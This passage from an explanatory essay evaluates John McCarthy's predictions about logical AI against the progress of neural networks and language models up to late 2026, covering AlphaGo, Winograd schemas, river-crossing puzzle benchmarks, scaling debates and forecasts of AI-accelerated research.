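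In the same slides, he wrote that biological approaches such as neural nets "should work eventually", though they would have to become more general. Their success might not bring the understanding he wanted from logic, as his concession about learning systems implied. In the FAQ, he described a race between the biological approach and his own in which "both racers seem to be walking".

His requirements, however, were meant for every approach. According to the slides, they apply equally to a logical program and a neural net. According to an abstract of one of his lectures, published by the University of Toronto, the problems also arise in biological approaches. He suggested that researchers using other methods would also have to face elaboration tolerance, and that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet".

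This is convincing if the requirements are abilities, because a machine that couldn't cope with an unexpected oar wouldn't match people at achieving goals in the world, whatever was inside it. It is much less convincing if they are parts that a designer has to build. McCarthy seems to have meant abilities, since he doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for each item on his list. But the barometer and missionaries examples show only that a program must somehow take in new facts, not that anyone has to work out a theory of how it does so. He thought the theory was the part that needed new ideas.

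### The record of logical AI

Researchers worked on logical AI for decades without reaching its goal. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*, presented in 1958, proposed a program called the Advice Taker that would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises in a formal language. In 2006, he wrote that programs with this kind of common sense were still lacking, and that the paper's ideas were "not enough" because they left out nonmonotonic reasoning.

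In 1986, McCarthy had hoped that a simple theory of abnormality would cover all his applications of nonmonotonic reasoning. It didn't work when he tried it, but he still thought that a single nonmonotonic method would work for all of them.

He thought the largest gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. General-purpose theorem provers can in principle use any facts stated in their language, but they run very slowly because they have little guidance on which facts to combine. The Advice Taker was supposed to solve this by accepting advice about heuristics as ordinary sentences. Almost 40 years later, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had been able to "get a start on the problem". In October 2006, McCarthy still had no specific proposals for programs that reason about their own reasoning methods.

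McCarthy replied that his critics confused logic with particular logical languages. A logical language comes with a choice of concepts and symbols, and if one choice fails, another may succeed. He believed that first-order logic with the right symbols can express anything that can be expressed at all, just as a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can. He invited pessimists to prove a theorem showing that logic, or some particular set of concepts, was inadequate for common sense.

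McCarthy was right that the failure of one language doesn't refute logic. But he could have said the same after a hundred failures, so his reply gives little reason to expect success. Even if a suitable language exists, people still have to find it, and a program has to reason in it quickly enough to be useful. McCarthy was also less generous to the alternatives. He pointed out that researchers had been looking for something better than logic since the 1950s and still had nothing ready for the common sense informatic situation, but logic wasn't ready for it either, after almost as many years of work.

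## How his claims fared against deep learning

Neural networks are now far ahead in the race McCarthy described in the FAQ. The leading AI systems of December 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. Some of McCarthy's claims about what machines would need and what they would be able to do have held up much better than others.

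| McCarthy's claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger neural nets will not be enough | Unresolved | Networks grew enormously, but their design and training changed too |
| Go programs must analyse parts of the board separately | Refuted | AlphaGo won without anyone programming this |
| Programs will eventually learn by reading | Borne out | Language models get most of their knowledge from text |
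| A system can learn only what it can represent | Borne out | True of any system, but it held networks back far less than he implied |
| The computers of the late 1970s were fast enough | Unresolved | Nobody has found the program, and current methods need vastly more speed |
| AI could improve itself by thinking about AI | Unresolved | AI speeds up AI research, but people still direct it |
| Household robot servants are unlikely before about 2037 | Unresolved | Ten years remain, and robots still do best in controlled settings |

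### Go without subpositions

McCarthy's claim about Go is the clearest failure, because he named the mechanism that Go programs were missing. In his 2004 slides, he wrote that work on analysing a position in parts had hardly started, and that this was why Go programs were so much weaker than chess programs. He did say in the FAQ that he expected researchers to overcome this "scandalous weakness" sooner or later. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

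Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo's method in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to suggest likely moves, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A second network estimated who would win from the whole board position. A search program used both networks to explore only the promising lines. In its match against the European champion, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov, so it didn't win by the brute-force search McCarthy complained about in chess.

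AlphaGo's networks may have learned to analyse local fights on their own. McCarthy could therefore have been right that this skill matters, but he was wrong that programmers had to understand it first. There is also some evidence that such networks learn it imperfectly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a strategy that beat KataGo, a later and stronger program, in over 97 percent of games. It worked by getting KataGo to miss a threat to a large ring of its own stones, which a decent amateur would have noticed by examining that group separately.

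### Reading, representation and speed

McCarthy did better on learning. In the FAQ, he said people would eventually build a "child machine" that could learn from reading and experience, though the programs of 2007 didn't understand language well enough. Programs can now learn from reading. In 2004 he had also asked what a designer must build in before a system can learn from books. Surprisingly little turned out to be necessary, just a suitable network and a rule that adjusts its connections whenever it predicts the next word badly. Learning from physical experience, as a child does, has progressed much more slowly.

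McCarthy's point about representation could hardly be wrong, but the implied criticism, that learning systems could represent too little to get far, has held up poorly. MYCIN had no terms for expressing that the last patient with the same symptoms had died. A doctor can tell a language model this, and the model can take it into account without a programmer adding new terms.

The claim about old computers looks worst when judged by current methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that training most of the company's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1977, could do about 160 million operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 20 billion years.

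However, McCarthy said those computers were fast enough *if* people knew how to program them, and better programs do keep reducing the computation needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued for another 13 years, a Cray-1 could do the equivalent of a 10^26-operation training run in about a year and a half. There is no particular reason to expect this, and the machine's eight megabytes of memory might be too small anyway. McCarthy also wrote in the FAQ that parallelism "presents no advantages" in itself, except where extreme speed is required. Deep learning turned out to require such speed, and companies now train models on many thousands of chips at once.

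### A pronoun test for common sense

Hector Levesque, whom McCarthy had listed in 2004 among the contributors to logical AI, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. It consists of pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big." The question is what "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't help, so a person uses what they know about putting things in containers.

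According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 Winograd schema examples scored 57.1 percent, in 2018. Guessing gets about half right. A year later the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1 percent, about as well as people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) attributes such scores to large language models that researchers had trained further on similar problems.

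*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* attributes machines' success on the test to weaknesses that a system could exploit without human-level intelligence. That is probably right, though people tend to find such weaknesses after a machine passes. McCarthy's own terms suggest a more basic limitation. Each question supplies the two possible answers, so it is a bounded problem, and a system can get full marks without working out which facts might matter.

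### River crossings, longer and stranger

McCarthy's variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle come closer to testing that, because each adds a fact the solver has to account for. In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) gave the original puzzle and 16 of his variations to four language models from 2024. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Ultra solved none of the 17, GPT-4 solved three, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved seven. GPT-4 solved five when it could write and run programs, but it tended to reuse the standard solution. For example, it gave the usual plan even when one missionary could walk on water and seven crossings would have been enough.

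One of o1-preview's seven answers marked correct was wrong. The answer key lists the puzzle with five missionaries, five cannibals and a boat for three as unsolvable, the same mistake McCarthy made and Lee corrected, but it can be solved in eleven crossings. (With M for a missionary and C for a cannibal, the crossings are CCC over, C back, CC over, C back, MMM over, MC back, MMM over, C back, CCC over, C back, CC over.) o1-preview had also called the puzzle impossible, so its score should be six.

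Ishay and Lee also tried a hybrid that McCarthy might have liked. A language model translated each puzzle into a logical language for describing actions, and a separate reasoning program searched for the plan. The hybrid did about as well as o1-preview on its own. But people could fix its faulty programs with an average of 3.1 corrections each, whereas 50 rounds of corrections to GPT-4's plain answers didn't help.

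The best-known tests made the puzzle longer instead of adding new kinds of facts. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested whether reasoning models could get pairs of actors and agents across a river when no actor could be with someone else's agent unless their own agent was there. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but it failed to get three pairs across in a boat for two, which takes 11. The researchers concluded that such models lack general problem-solving ability and suggested that they may have seen few larger river-crossing puzzles in training.

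Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models as failing on impossible puzzles. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) They dropped those cases and replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs. This is a fair answer, since the mistake didn't explain the failures on solvable puzzles.

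Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of a range of solvable cases. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This task is simple despite its length, because repeatedly sending two pairs over and one pair back is always safe and takes 197 crossings. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few moves are safe. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

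Newer models did better on the hard cases too. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. On river crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable at every level, while the others often broke down from the second level on. The best models had therefore largely overcome this weakness within a year of the Apple paper. The general pattern persisted, though, since all six failed at the hardest level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

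Even a very long river-crossing puzzle is bounded, though, because everything that matters is in its rules. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a set of 820 problems from Meta, includes one much more like McCarthy's. A 60 kg person must take a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a dove across on a raft that holds 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage and the dove weigh 1 kg each, and holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. The textbook version takes seven crossings, but this one takes only three, because the person can take the goat over, return alone, and bring everything else at a total of 67 kg. Four leading models from early 2026 earned 80 percent of the marks on average, with credit for partly correct answers.

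The same models scored only 48 percent on a question that asks where and when a meeting mentioned in a letter dated 1955 took place. The letterhead has a five-digit ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. Most answers treated it as genuine. The question gives no clue that the history of postal codes matters, which makes it a good example of the common sense informatic situation. But the models would score higher on typical questions, because these problems had to be ones that at least two of three leading models got wrong.

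In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people answered familiar riddles and altered versions with the trick removed. In one familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Across 30 such pairs, nine models got 84.9 percent of the familiar riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones right, while 100 human participants got 50.5 and 80.5 percent. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

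The models answered without extended reasoning, so 50.7 percent probably understates what they could do. Still, they too readily treated the puzzle as a familiar one, which is almost the reverse of the error made by McCarthy's inventive dunce, who kept thinking of possibilities nobody had mentioned.

Language models have a good deal of elaboration tolerance, since anyone can change a puzzle for them in plain English, but they don't yet account for each change as reliably as a careful person would. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current failure rates are probably lower.

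### Whether scale or new ideas did it

McCarthy's "No" to bigger neural nets is harder to judge because networks improved in several ways at once. People who credit scale can argue that he rejected the approach that worked, since most of the techniques are old. Researchers were training networks in the 1980s by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection, and were using networks to predict the next word by 2003. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that prediction errors fell smoothly as networks, data and computation grew, while details of a network's shape mattered little.

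The other side credits ideas that nobody had in 2004, above all the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and compressed everything so far into a fixed-size summary. A transformer can use every earlier word directly, and it learns which ones matter for the next prediction. Researchers then found that pretraining such a network on general text gave it skills for many tasks. From 2024, companies added reinforcement learning for reasoning. In this method, a model writes out long attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

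Prediction and reinforcement learning both have roots well before 2004, so the transformer is the best candidate for a fundamental new idea. One way to judge its importance is to ask whether larger versions of the networks of McCarthy's day would have done as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, a network design from 1997, at increasing amounts of computation. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and the switch to it accounted for most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that the study could explain. A big enough LSTM might still have worked, but it would have needed far more computation.

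Kaplan, whose 2020 work is among the best evidence for the importance of scale, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Neither his statement nor the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues settles the dispute, because algorithmic progress can mean one brilliant idea or many small refinements. Much of it may be small refinements, which Armstrong and colleagues would call "grind".

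McCarthy was probably right that enlarging the networks of 2004 would not have been enough. But he expected the new ideas to include a way to represent common sense, and the transformer does not provide one. It is a general way of learning from data, and its value became clear only with the huge amounts of computation he thought unnecessary.

Many researchers in 2025 thought that ideas were still missing. In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Both opinions predate the advances of 2026, so we should be somewhat less confident in them.

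### How close AI is to human level

By McCarthy's definition, human-level AI doesn't exist in December 2026, although AI now beats almost everyone at some very hard problems. It has settled the Riemann hypothesis and the question of how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers. As Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. The model's result contradicted many researchers' expectation that the exponent would be 2.

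Results on ordinary office work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI hand-graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is close to McCarthy's problem of working out what matters. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. McCarthy never specified which humans a program had to equal, and Epoch's employees are a demanding comparison.

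AI is further behind at acting in the physical world. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the best model completed 61 of 100 attempts at simulated tasks. A production line is much more predictable than a kitchen with children and pets. The doubt McCarthy expressed in *AI: The Second Wave* about household servants therefore still looks reasonable, though it could be proved wrong in the decade that remains.

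His claim about self-improvement may be settled sooner. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Partly because of such evidence, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The group now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast relies heavily on an estimate from one company, and faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the messier work that Epoch tested. But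 if it is roughly right, robot servants could also arrive well before 2037.
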